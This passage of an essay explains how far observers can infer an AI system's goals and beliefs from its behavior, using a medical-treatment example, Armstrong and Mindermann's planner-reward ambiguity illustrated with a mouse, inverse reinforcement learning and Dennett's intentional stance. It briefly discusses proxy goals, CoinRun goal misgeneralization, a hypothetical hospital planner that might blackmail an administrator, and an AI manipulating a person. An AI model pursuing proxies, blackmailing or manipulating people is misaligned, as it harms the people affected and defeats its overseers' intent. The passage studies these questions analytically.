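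- In the other model, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 for none. Treatment 0 then cures 80% and treatment 1 cures 40%.

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but an AI that believes the first will choose treatment 1 and an AI that believes the second will choose treatment 0.

Treatment 1 worked for everyone at level 1, but that does not guarantee that the AI will choose it. Those patients reached that level without the drug, and whatever put them there may also affect how they respond to treatment. If the observer could assume that the AI believes there is no such connection, the gap would be exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in favor of treatment 1. Without that assumption, the observer has to allow for the worst and best cases.

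Treatment 1 must work for A and D, so its success rate under the second drug is between 40% and 100%. Treatment 0 must work for D and fail for A, so its rate is between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1's rate minus treatment 0's therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Before seeing any data, the observer had a range of −1 to 1. The new range is 40% narrower, but it still includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

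The attribution has still gained some content. Suppose treatment 0 were so expensive that the AI counted its use as a loss of 0.5. Treatment 0 can be better by at most 0.4, which is less than that loss, so the observer could confidently predict that the AI would choose treatment 1. Knowing the goal without the data would not have been enough to make this prediction.

The range depends mainly on how common the new condition was in training. Let p be the share of training patients who were already at level 1, and let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of the two treatments among them. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the gap lies within

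p × (s₁ − s₀) ± (1 − p).

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.5 ± 0.6, which gives −0.4 and 0.8 again. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the patients had been at level 1. Even if treatment 1 had cured every patient at that level and treatment 0 had cured none, more than half of all patients would have had to be at level 1.

That is awkward for the predictive criterion, which concerns new situations. If a condition never came up in training, p is 0 and the range is again −1 to 1. For example, the coin in CoinRun was always at the wall in training, so an agent that wants coins might believe it can't pick up a coin anywhere else.

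Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove that whenever their test fails to rule out an action, some world model fits the data and makes that action the best one. A better analysis of the same data therefore could not rule out the action either.

The calculation also doesn't use the AI's choices in training. It needs only the success rates, which an observer could get from an ordinary clinical trial without watching the AI. The AI's behavior matters only as evidence that it is grounded and has the goal. The range therefore measures how much anyone who knows only the facts of training can infer about the new situation.

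### What widens and narrows the range

Bellot, Richens and Everitt recalculate the range under several other assumptions:

| Situation | Range for the gap |
|---|---|
| Grounded AI, second drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Same as the first, but the AI pursues a proxy for cures | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Patients at level 1 in an older population, where 90% are at that level | −0.55 to 1 |
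| Something unspecified changes about blood pressure | −1 to 1 |

They estimated the range for a slightly inaccurate AI by sampling probabilities close to the true ones, which can miss the extremes. If the AI's probability for each treatment can be off by up to 0.1, the exact range is −0.6 to 0.9.

The proxy is the AI's own idea of what counts as a cure. The analysis assumes that the AI recognizes at least 90% of real cures, but sets no limit on how often it also counts failures as cures. The lack of a limit accounts for most of the change at the lower end of the range, since even a proxy that recognized every real cure would give a range of −0.6 to 0.8. If nothing connects the proxy to real cures, the range is −1 to 1.

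An AI may also ignore small differences between its options. If it reliably notices only differences above 0.1, the observer can rule out an action only when it is sure to be worse than another option by more than 0.1.

The last row of the table is the worst case. If the AI learns only that blood pressure will work differently from now on, it may believe that every patient will end up at a blood pressure level where nobody has seen that kind of patient treated. No training data can then rule out either treatment. The older population is a better case because the AI knows how common each level has become, though not why.

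Training in several environments can narrow the range and never widens it. Suppose the second drug sets cholesterol as well as blood pressure to a new level, and 40% of ordinary patients already have both new levels. In an earlier trial, doctors set only blood pressure to its new level, and 80% of the patients had the new cholesterol level anyway. If the AI is also grounded in that trial, the outcome is undetermined only for the other 20%, and the width of the range falls from 1.2 to 0.4.

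The observer can't determine some of the AI's beliefs, however much they see. For example, the observer might want to know whether the AI thinks patients in one group would have done better in another. If 60% of those patients recover, the AI could believe that any share of them, from none to all, would have recovered in the other group.

### What is left for the prior to decide

An observer can conclude that the gap is at least −0.4 without weighting any world model above another or excluding very strange ones. So some prediction is possible without a prior over world models, which counts against the claim that predicting new behavior only moves the problem into a prior.

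In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) construct a prior that gives some weight to every causal model of variables with finitely many values, and train a network to approximate what a Bayesian with that prior would conclude. With unlimited data, the range of answers that keep some probability converges to the range the data allow. Within that range, the probabilities still come from the original prior, restricted to the models that fit the data.

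In the medical AI example, one observer might consider every success rate within the two treatments' ranges equally likely, and the two rates independent. This observer would put the probability that the AI chooses treatment 1 at about 78%. Another observer might suspect that treatment 1 works badly when a drug has changed the patient's blood pressure, and put the probability at 10%. They will agree on −0.4 and 0.8, but more training data of the same kind won't bring their probabilities together.

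Bellot and Dhir found that extra data can help very little. They estimated ranges for the answers to various causal questions about pairs of yes-or-no variables, where each answer is a probability between 0 and 1. The average width of these ranges fell only from 0.67 with 50 samples to 0.63 with 400.

The claim that predicting new behavior only moves the problem into a prior therefore holds except at the ends of the range. In a condition that never came up in training, every case falls between those ends, so the claim always holds there.

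A critic could add that even the ends depend on a crude prior, because the observer has given zero weight to systems that are incompetent in training, that don't choose what they think best, or that pursue something unconnected to the training signal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt call causal models and rational behavior "inductive biases", but "prior" would be the better word because they are the observer's assumptions. They still differ from a bare preference for one world model over another if people can test them without first seeing what the system does in the situation they want to predict.

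### Testing the assumptions one at a time

Competence is the easiest to test. If experimenters know a system's goal, they can work out some of its beliefs from where its choices change. Levine illustrates this with another pair of treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients who have a hidden factor, B cures 60% of those who don't, and neither helps anyone else. The experimenters vary the share of patients with the factor and tell the system what the share is. A well-informed system switches from B to A when the share passes 40%, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. A system that switches at 50% acts as if it believed the two treatments were equally effective.

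Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to whole networks of causes. If a system does well under a wide enough range of such changes, its choices determine an approximately correct causal model of everything relevant to its goal. But an observer who knows that a system is this competent hardly needs its choices to find out what it believes, because its beliefs are close to the facts and the observer can study those instead.

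Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals with several steps. They give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making an action succeed at most r times in n attempts or more than r times. The agent's choice reveals which goal it treats as more achievable, and the value of r at which it switches reveals roughly how often it expects the action to succeed. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

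√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where δ says how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. With P = 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, a perfect agent's implied belief is within 0.1 of the truth. An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible is still within about 0.14. The proof needs no axioms of rationality, but it does need goals with several steps. An agent that is only good at bringing about immediate results could have almost any world model.

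Two follow-ups relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments the agent can't fully see. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no real agent is equally competent everywhere. They prove that an imperfect agent that responds only to its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one piece of the environment at a time.

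For a piece that passes, with P = 0.5, goals of up to 49 steps and a 5% shortfall, their guarantee puts the agent's implied belief within 0.025 of the truth. However, the experimenter must know the true probability beforehand, so the test can confirm that a system is grounded in familiar matters but can't show what it believes about unfamiliar ones. Lu and colleagues also prove that a world model reconstructed from the agent's behavior must differ from the real environment outside the pieces that pass.

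People can also test whether a system makes good use of what it knows. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Everitt and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier, to a range of language models and reports that most did not make full use of their abilities. This suggests that exact maximization was a poor assumption for language models at that time.

Arghal and colleagues tried to read their maze-solving model's beliefs from its internal activity by training a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement is probably chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal in an open maze. The reconstructed maps were also imprecise, and the model's moves matched the real maze slightly better than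 they matched the maps. Still, the method separates bad moves caused by a wrong belief from those caused by a lack of effort, which behavior alone would not do.

The link between the training signal and the goal is harder to test. The medical AI's own idea of a cure doesn't appear in any record, so nobody can count how often it matches real cures. Experimenters have to find cases where the intended goal and a likely proxy require different actions, or rely on how similar training has turned out before. For this assumption, the calculation still needs the prior over goals that it was supposed to avoid, or evidence that would justify one.

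The prediction also assumes that the AI uses the same world model in the new situation as in training, apart from the change it knows about. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. Then they trained it further on a small set of correct gravitational forces and had it predict others. Its predictions were poor and implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data the researchers used.

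A system like this may not have a single world model that covers both orbits and forces. If it doesn't, a range calculated from its success with orbits would be too narrow to cover what it does with forces, even though the system had passed every test of competence in training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up on this result by studying how a transformer's inductive biases affect which world model it learns, so evidence about training may help us infer a system's beliefs as well as its goals.

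Observers can also look for this problem by making many harmless changes and checking whether the system's choices stay within the calculated limits. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a related test, in which researchers infer a language model's beliefs from some of its answers and use them to predict its other decisions, including some in subject areas they did not use to build the predictor.

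## Why complete knowledge of behavior still leaves the goal open

Suppose someone solved all the problems described so far, and an observer knew exactly how the environment worked and knew a system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The observer would have nothing left to predict, and so would need no prior over generalizations, but might still not know what the system wanted.

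Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for a simple model of an agent. A reward function R assigns a number to every action in every state. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can explain any policy π when paired with some planner, because one possible planner returns π whichever reward function it receives.

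The proof was developed with people in mind, but it applies equally to mice and machines. Researchers would like AI systems to learn what people want by observing them, but people make systematic mistakes, so a bad result can reflect either an odd wish or a bad plan.

### Five explanations of one mouse

A mouse lives in two rooms. The left one has a few crumbs, and the right one has a large cheese. In either room, the mouse can stay and eat or cross to the other. It always crosses from the left room and stays in the right one. This is its whole policy, one of four possible if it never randomizes.

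The natural explanation is that the mouse plans ahead and likes cheese much more than crumbs. Suppose a step spent eating cheese is worth 1, a step spent eating crumbs is worth 0.2, and a step spent crossing is worth 0. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Staying with the cheese forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so crossing to the cheese and staying there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying with the crumbs forever is worth 2, so the mouse crosses.

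Four other pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy:

| Pair | What the planner does | Left: stay | Left: cross | Right: stay | Right: cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gets the best long-run total | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Crosses from the left and stays on the right, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
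| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reversed | Gets the worst long-run total | −0.2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The indifferent mouse wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. The greedy mouse wants only to do what it does, a trivial goal that every policy maximizes. The anti-greedy mouse hates what it does, but does it because it always picks the action it likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs of goal and decision rule degenerate.

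For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p would choose for that function's negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged. The reversed mouse hates food, and cheese most of all. Eating cheese forever gives it a total reward of −10, the lowest total possible, and its planner always chooses that outcome.

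If each of the four rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of them, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners assign it the mouse's policy. So if all planners and all reward functions start out equally likely, the 81 reward functions are still equally likely after the observer has learned everything the mouse would ever do.

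### Why simplicity doesn't select the intended pair

Most of these explanations sound absurd, but preferring the simplest pair does little to rule out the degenerate ones. As with agents and devices, a few extra lines turn a program for any pair that fits the policy into a program for the policy itself, and then into a program for a degenerate pair. If those lines take c bits in total, no explanation of the policy can be more than c bits simpler than the degenerate ones.

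The reversed pair differs from the intended one by two minus signs. If these take 10 bits, the universal prior favors the cheese-lover over the cheese-hater by about 1,000 to 1. This ratio assumes a language in which planners maximize by default. Engineers often write programs that minimize a loss function, and in a language built around minimizing, the cheese-lover would need the extra signs and the odds would be reversed.

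Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalizing slow programs. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy, so the penalty doesn't count against it. The greedy planner looks slower, because it has to run the policy again for every action it considers, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can avoid the repetition. Another suggestion is to require that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

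The proof holds only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a planner or turning a policy into a reward function take few bits. This excludes languages contrived to favor one pair of planner and reward function. The constant c has a definite value for any given language, but how small it must be for the language to count as reasonable is left to intuition.

They also don't prove that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. If an agent plans toward a reward, the intended pair might be the shortest program for its policy, and a simplicity prior would then rank it first, though perhaps only by a few bits. They conjecture that for people the intended pair is more complex. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, so the intended pair would have to specify how much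 of each price was a mistake. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the policy includes the same prices and so is complicated too. A better argument is that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and individuals change their minds about what is rational. If two people who know every price a shopper would pay can still disagree about which prices are mistakes, the answer probably requires information that the prices don't contain. Whether or not the conjecture is true, the reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one.

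The same trick works in physics, where one can explain everything that happens by simple laws acting on initial conditions, or by a "law" that lists every event and ignores the initial conditions. This is less of a problem for physics because physicists can watch the same laws act on many different initial conditions, while nobody can watch the mouse's planner act on any reward function except the mouse's own.

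### Ambiguities that experiments can remove

Researchers who infer rewards from behavior have long known about milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every number in the mouse's reward function, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change which policy is best. These ambiguities are harmless because the mouse's preferences stay the same.

Other changes to the reward function seem to change the goal but leave behavior the same. For example, a new reward function could give 9 for crossing to the right, 0 for staying there and −10 for crossing back, with crumbs still worth 0.2. This seems to describe a mouse that likes going to the right-hand room and doesn't care about cheese. The long-run advantage of each action over the alternative is exactly what it was before (0.7 for crossing from the left and 1.9 for staying on the right), so even a mouse that makes more mistakes when less is at stake would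 behave the same way under both reward functions.

The general method, called potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds 0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Here Φ is 0 on the left and 10 on the right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which changes to the reward leave behavior the same when the planner is known, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For a common model of a noisily rational agent, the only such changes are potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. A perfect planner's behavior reveals less about the reward, because it shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

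An experimenter can tell the mouse's two possible reward functions apart by locking the door. If the mouse wants food, it will stay with the crumbs, since pushing at the door earns nothing. If it gets a reward of 9 for every attempt to cross, it will push at the door forever. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a more general result, a 2021 theorem by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments that work differently enough determines its rewards up to an added constant.

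Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the result of an action, data from one environment may put no limit on an action's average reward in another environment where its results have different probabilities. But more experiments can reduce this ambiguity.

These results all assume that the observer knows the planner. Without that assumption, locking the door only adds a third state to the mouse's policy. If the mouse stays with the crumbs in that state, the same three explanations still fit. The mouse may be indifferent and acting out of habit, it may be greedy and doing what it wants, or it may hate crumbs and be choosing what is worst for itself. Observing it in every possible environment would only produce a longer policy, to which the same theorem applies.

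### What no prediction can settle

Because all five pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, no predictive test can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann express the difficulty as a probability:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p.

A goal assigns probabilities to behavior only when combined with a prior over planners, P(p). Once the observer knows the policy, every planner-goal pair that produces it has a likelihood of 1, so the odds between the cheese-lover and the cheese-hater stay at their prior value.

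An observer who is certain of the right policy still can't tell whether the mouse loves cheese or hates it. This changes what the objection to the predictive criterion should be. The relocation claim is that the criterion only moves underdetermination into a prior over ways of generalizing, but this observer has no uncertainty left in that prior. Evidence about how training generalizes won't remove the remaining underdetermination, because the share of training runs that match the predicted behavior is the same for all five pairs, and training that rewards behavior would reward them all equally.

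The predictive criterion can therefore test a goal only in combination with a planner. "It wants cheese" with good planning predicts the same behavior as "it hates cheese" with perfectly bad planning, so both pass.

Not knowing whether the mouse's reward function is R or −R doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict where the mouse will go next, but it matters to someone who wants to help it. Suppose a helper has to choose a policy for the mouse, which starts in the left room. Under R, the best policy is worth 9 and the worst is worth 0. Keeping the mouse with the crumbs is worth 2 in the long run under R. Compared with the best policy, the mouse then loses 7 if it loves cheese (R) and 2 if it hates cheese (−R). The two losses add up to 9 for any policy, so one of them is always at least 4.5. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows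 that a helper who knows nothing about the reward function can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

### Assuming that the system is roughly rational

In practice, nobody takes the cheese-hating mouse seriously, because people assume that what others do usually makes some sense. This assumption, which is part of Dennett's intentional stance, rules out the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, under which the mouse does as badly as it can.

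An observer who simply looked for the most rational interpretation would prefer one of the other degenerate pairs. The greedy mouse is perfectly rational by its own standard, since it gets the highest possible reward at every step, and the indifferent mouse can't do badly when everything is worth 0. Any real agent with biases does worse by its own standard than either mouse.

Randomness in an agent's choices doesn't help identify its goal. Rawat and Rust point out that if the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, a standard model of noisy planning reproduces those probabilities exactly. For a mouse that crosses nine times in ten, the reward is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for crossing and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for staying.

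The observer also has to restrict the possible goals. Dennett's method does this by attributing to a thing the desires it ought to have, given its circumstances. A mouse ought to want food, and has no obvious reason to want to cross from left-hand rooms for its own sake. With both restrictions, the intentional stance gives a sensible answer for this mouse, but the restrictions are the observer's assumptions, and the mouse's policy would be the same if they were false.

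Goal attributions can be false because the observer is wrong about how well the animal plans. A second mouse, for example, stays in whichever room it is in. If it plans ahead, crumbs must be worth at least 0.9 to it, or it would cross to the cheese. If it is short-sighted, crumbs may be worth only 0.2, and it stays because 0.2 now is better than the 0 it gets for crossing. In that case, an observer who assumes good planning will wrongly conclude that carrying the mouse to the cheese would hardly benefit it.

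Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much rationality an observer has to assume. They simulated twelve agents moving around grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or noisy. A neural network had to learn both the agent's planner and its rewards from its moves. The researchers scored the learned rewards by planning perfectly with them and measuring the outcome as a percentage of the best possible result.

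| Assumption about the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Roughly rational at first, then adjusted to fit the behavior | 86.4% |
| None | 2.6% |

So a loose assumption of rationality worked better than a strict one, and having no assumption was much worse than either. But the network with no assumption was the best at predicting behavior. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started out assuming rationality. Yet the rewards it had learned for that planner scored 2.6%, compared with 88.5% for the other network's.

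This is close to an experimental version of the theorem. The network with no assumption scored 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that its rewards contained almost no information and that its predictions came almost entirely from its planner, much as with the indifferent planner. Someone who chose between the two networks by the predictive criterion would have picked the one with worthless rewards.

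Assuming rationality isn't always best, even when it gives usable answers. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a rational person who would keep away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, and an optimist who risks the hole to reach the larger reward. The optimist's behavior reveals which reward they prefer, which the rational person's behavior wouldn't, but only to an observer who already knows about the optimism. Methods for inferring goals still mostly assume some rationality. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), for example, works out what a demonstrator intended from a few examples by modeling the demonstrator as a planner with limited rationality.

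### Adding assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Nobody can deduce these from behavior alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about one another's wishes and errors. Most people would say that a shopper who pays more because of an irrelevant number has made a mistake, and that one who pays more for better chocolate has not.

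One such assumption is that an agent's goal is known in some tasks. Shah and colleagues trained their network to learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then had it infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The method scored 89.5%. Using known rewards also weakens the contrast with physics, because the observer now sees the same planner act on many reward functions. Rawat and Rust describe a similar study of professional tennis players, which assumed that a server wants to win the game and used this to infer what servers believed about their chances. Assuming a known goal is safe enough in tennis but much less safe for a trained AI system, since the CoinRun agents show that a system can do well in training without having the goal its developers intended.

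Evidence from inside an agent can help too. In a poker example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand, either because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence. These goals are opposites in this hand. If we could see that her reasoning used only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know which parts of her reasoning were about the cards and which were about Bob, and those parts are not labeled in her brain.

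Asking Alice would also require an assumption, because her answer is part of her behavior. The indifferent planner can produce the sentence "I wanted the money" as easily as it produces a bet. Her answer is evidence of what she wants only if people usually know what they want and report it truthfully. AI developers make a similar assumption when they learn a reward function from people's choices between examples of behavior, a common method that requires a model of how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in the way the model assumes, rather than only improving the model.

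### Changing the planner

The five pairs predict the same behavior only as long as the planner stays the same. If someone gave the mouse a planner that maximizes total long-run reward, without changing its reward function, the cheese-lover would carry on as before. The reversed mouse would avoid all food by crossing back and forth forever. The anti-greedy mouse would stay when in the left room and leave when in the right one. The greedy mouse would not change, but it would behave differently from the cheese-lover if the new planner were short-sighted, because the cheese-lover would then settle for the crumbs.

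As far as the policy goes, calling the mouse a cheese-hater is only an odd way of describing a cheese-lover, just as minimizing costs is the same as maximizing their negatives. The two descriptions differ in substance only if the planner and the reward function correspond to separate things in the mouse, so that one could change without the other.

To run the test, an experimenter has to know which part of the system is the planner. Otherwise the changed behavior is just more behavior to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a person whom an AI system has manipulated or coerced. Perhaps the person now wants something new, or perhaps the person wants the same things as before and the manipulation has overridden those wants. Both accounts fit everything the person does before and after the AI system intervenes.

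In some programs, the planner and the reward function are easy to find. A TicTacToe program that searches ahead may have its win condition on a separate line from the search, so a programmer can change either one without changing the other. With a trained network, someone would first have to find out whether it has separate parts that correspond to these at all.

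## Whether a goal adds anything to a good policy model

When Shah and colleagues compared networks that modeled other agents, the one that best predicted behavior had learned almost nothing about the agents' rewards. This fits the redundancy claim, which holds that an observer with a good policy model gains nothing by adding a goal.

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the argument its general form in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), which concerns theoretical terms, the words scientific theories use for unobservable things. Suppose a theory states that rats kept without water become thirsty, and that thirsty rats drink. It implies a law that doesn't mention thirst, which is that rats kept without water drink. Scientists can therefore replace a theoretical term that links observations with a law stating the link directly, and they don't need a term that links none. A theorem by the logician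 William Craig makes the replacement rigorous. For any theory whose axioms a computer could list, another theory has exactly the same observable consequences and uses no theoretical terms.

A goal looks like a term of this kind. "The mouse wants cheese" connects cheese being on the left with the mouse stepping left, and a policy model already contains that connection.

Hempel accepted Craig's theorem but not the conclusion. Craig's replacement theories usually have infinitely many axioms, so nobody could work with them. Scientists also use theories to reach conclusions that are only probable. Hempel's example is white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30°C. These laws don't imply that a lump with the first three properties will catch fire, because another substance might share them, so Craig's replacement theory doesn't link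 the smell to the fire. But a chemist who notices the first three properties will conclude that the lump is probably phosphorus and keep it below 30°C so that it doesn't catch fire.

Goals support the same sort of inference. If a mouse digs, climbs and swims to get to cheese, an observer will expect it to learn to press a lever for cheese, even though no law connects swimming with pressing levers.

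To predict whether a mouse that swims for cheese will also press a lever for it, an observer needs only the probability that it will, which can be stated without mentioning wanting. But without a record of mice that have met both water and levers, the obvious way to estimate that probability is to ask what the two behaviors have in common. Hempel's answer therefore defends using goals to make predictions that the record doesn't yet supply, but it doesn't show that goals would help an observer who already knew all these probabilities.

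### Goals as a way of sorting behavior

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope defend a version of the redundancy claim that they call goal reductionism. They hold that an AI system learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that talk of goals is just a way of sorting the resulting behavior. They contrast this with goal realism, which holds that a goal is a real part of the system and explains what it does. Some realists picture a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving goals, so that changing the goal in the slot would immediately redirect the engine.

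Their main example is an imaginary hospital planner. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system contains an explicit objective, but its behavior also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose.

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is for the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and the classifier gives this plan the best score. The system picks such a plan about 0.1% of the time with 10 proposals, and more than 99% of the time with 50,000. Belrose and Pope argue that even a huge number of proposals wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the administrator into canceling surgery. There is no reason to expect a classifier trained on past lawsuits to give a blackmail plan an extreme score.

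The example shows that an objective written inside a system can be a poor guide to its behavior, but it works partly because the classifier is crude. A component that predicted the actual consequences of each plan might rate blackmail very highly. The example also supports the redundancy claim less than it seems to. Someone who had only watched the system choose among 10 proposals would expect it to choose sensible plans from 50,000 too. An observer has to know about the classifier and the proposals to predict the endless cleaning.

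Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a separate goal slot. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully general engine has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that only work for that goal. Specializing therefore usually takes fewer resources.

One reply is that reusable search may arise for the same reason that networks learn to add instead of memorizing sums. A robot that has to reach any of 30 kinds of object in any of 40 buildings could learn 1,200 separate habits, or it could learn 30 targets, 40 maps and one way of finding routes. Large problems also break into smaller ones, so the robot can use the same search procedure many times within one task. But if it only ever has to reach one kind of object, representing the target separately has no advantage, and Millidge's point applies. I therefore expect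 separable goals mainly in systems that train on many goals. Nobody has made this argument formal, and some people who find it plausible have doubted that it applies to existing kinds of network.

Reductionism could also be true without making goals redundant. A traffic jam is just a lot of slow cars, but telling a driver there's a jam on the bridge is still more useful than describing each car.

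### What the policy takes as input

Much of this dispute depends on what the policy takes as input. Suppose an observer has watched a taxi driver go from the station to the hotel every day and has a policy model that predicts each turn from the taxi's position and destination. One morning the bridge on the usual route is closed. The model has no input for closed bridges, so it predicts the usual turn. An observer who has a map and thinks the driver is trying to reach the hotel can predict the detour.

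But the driver can see that the bridge is closed, so the driver's actual policy already includes a response to closed bridges, and anyone who had the complete policy could look that response up. Likewise, if a TicTacToe player receives the rules along with the board, its complete policy covers the reversed game. The goal adds a prediction only to the observer's incomplete model of the policy.

Extending the model to cover closed bridges is hard. If the city has 20 bridges, each open or closed, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The observer will see very few of them, but can use the goal and a map to predict behavior in all of them.

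Engineers who train robots from demonstrations face the same choice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inferring a demonstrator's reward function as a more generalizable alternative to copying the demonstrator's actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that a robot can't in general use a copied policy in an environment with new constraints, because the policy may violate them. A robot with a reward function can make a new plan that respects the constraints. However, several reward functions usually fit the demonstrations, and they can lead to different plans. For example, a driver who wants to reach the hotel quickly and one who wants a high fare may take the same bridge every day but choose different detours if the bridge closes.

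Some changes to a system don't come through its inputs. Someone might correct the map stored in a robot's memory, or give the robot twice as long to plan. Either change gives the robot a new policy, and a complete list of what it would have done under the old policy doesn't include what it will do now.

A defender of the redundancy claim could count every possible alteration of the robot as a further input. That would save the claim, but the "policy" would then be a complete account of how the robot's insides affect its behavior, including its goal slot if it has one. So the redundancy claim holds for a complete enough description but has little bearing on the incomplete ones that people actually have. A goal might make those descriptions shorter, reduce the number of links between causes and effects, or add predictions about what happens when someone alters the system.

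### Economy for a limited observer

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett illustrates how attributing goals simplifies prediction with a story about Martians who can predict human behavior by calculating the movement of every particle. A woman on the telephone repeats her husband's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. A human listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martians reach the same prediction after an enormous calculation. If they knew nothing of beliefs and desires, they would not understand how the human could make the prediction without that calculation.

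Dennett imagined Martians who predict everything by tracking particles, and he thought they would still miss something. A stockbroker can order shares by telephone, by letter or with a nod, and the market responds in the same way. These orders have almost nothing in common at the level of particles, so the Martians have no reason to group them. They can still calculate the effect of each order, so they lose no predictions by lacking this useful category.

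In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asked whether such categories are real or only convenient. As Sober explains the test, a sequence of n symbols has a pattern if a rule shorter than n symbols generates it, and is random otherwise. Dennett also allowed for patterns with mistakes in them. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in black and white stripes, with nine dots the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving a short rule for the stripes and then locating the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes about 90 bits plus the rule. With 90 wrong dots, listing the exceptions this way takes about 900 bits and saves nothing, but the stripe rule still gives the correct color for 90% of the dots.

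Observers can reasonably differ over how many mistakes to accept in return for a simpler rule, so two observers may find different patterns in the same dots. Dennett applied this to beliefs and desires and called the resulting view a mild form of realism. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, but the picture doesn't determine which trade-off an observer should make.

Whether goals are the more efficient choice for a particular kind of behavior is therefore an empirical question. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares goals with short scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go", an alternative that Dennett's Martians don't represent. The paper's method, ROTE, has a language model write many small programs that might explain what a character has done so far. It weights each program by how well it fits that behavior and uses the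 best ones to predict what comes next. The paper compares ROTE with AutoToM, which proposes goals and beliefs and works out which actions they would make sensible, and with asking a language model directly for the next action.

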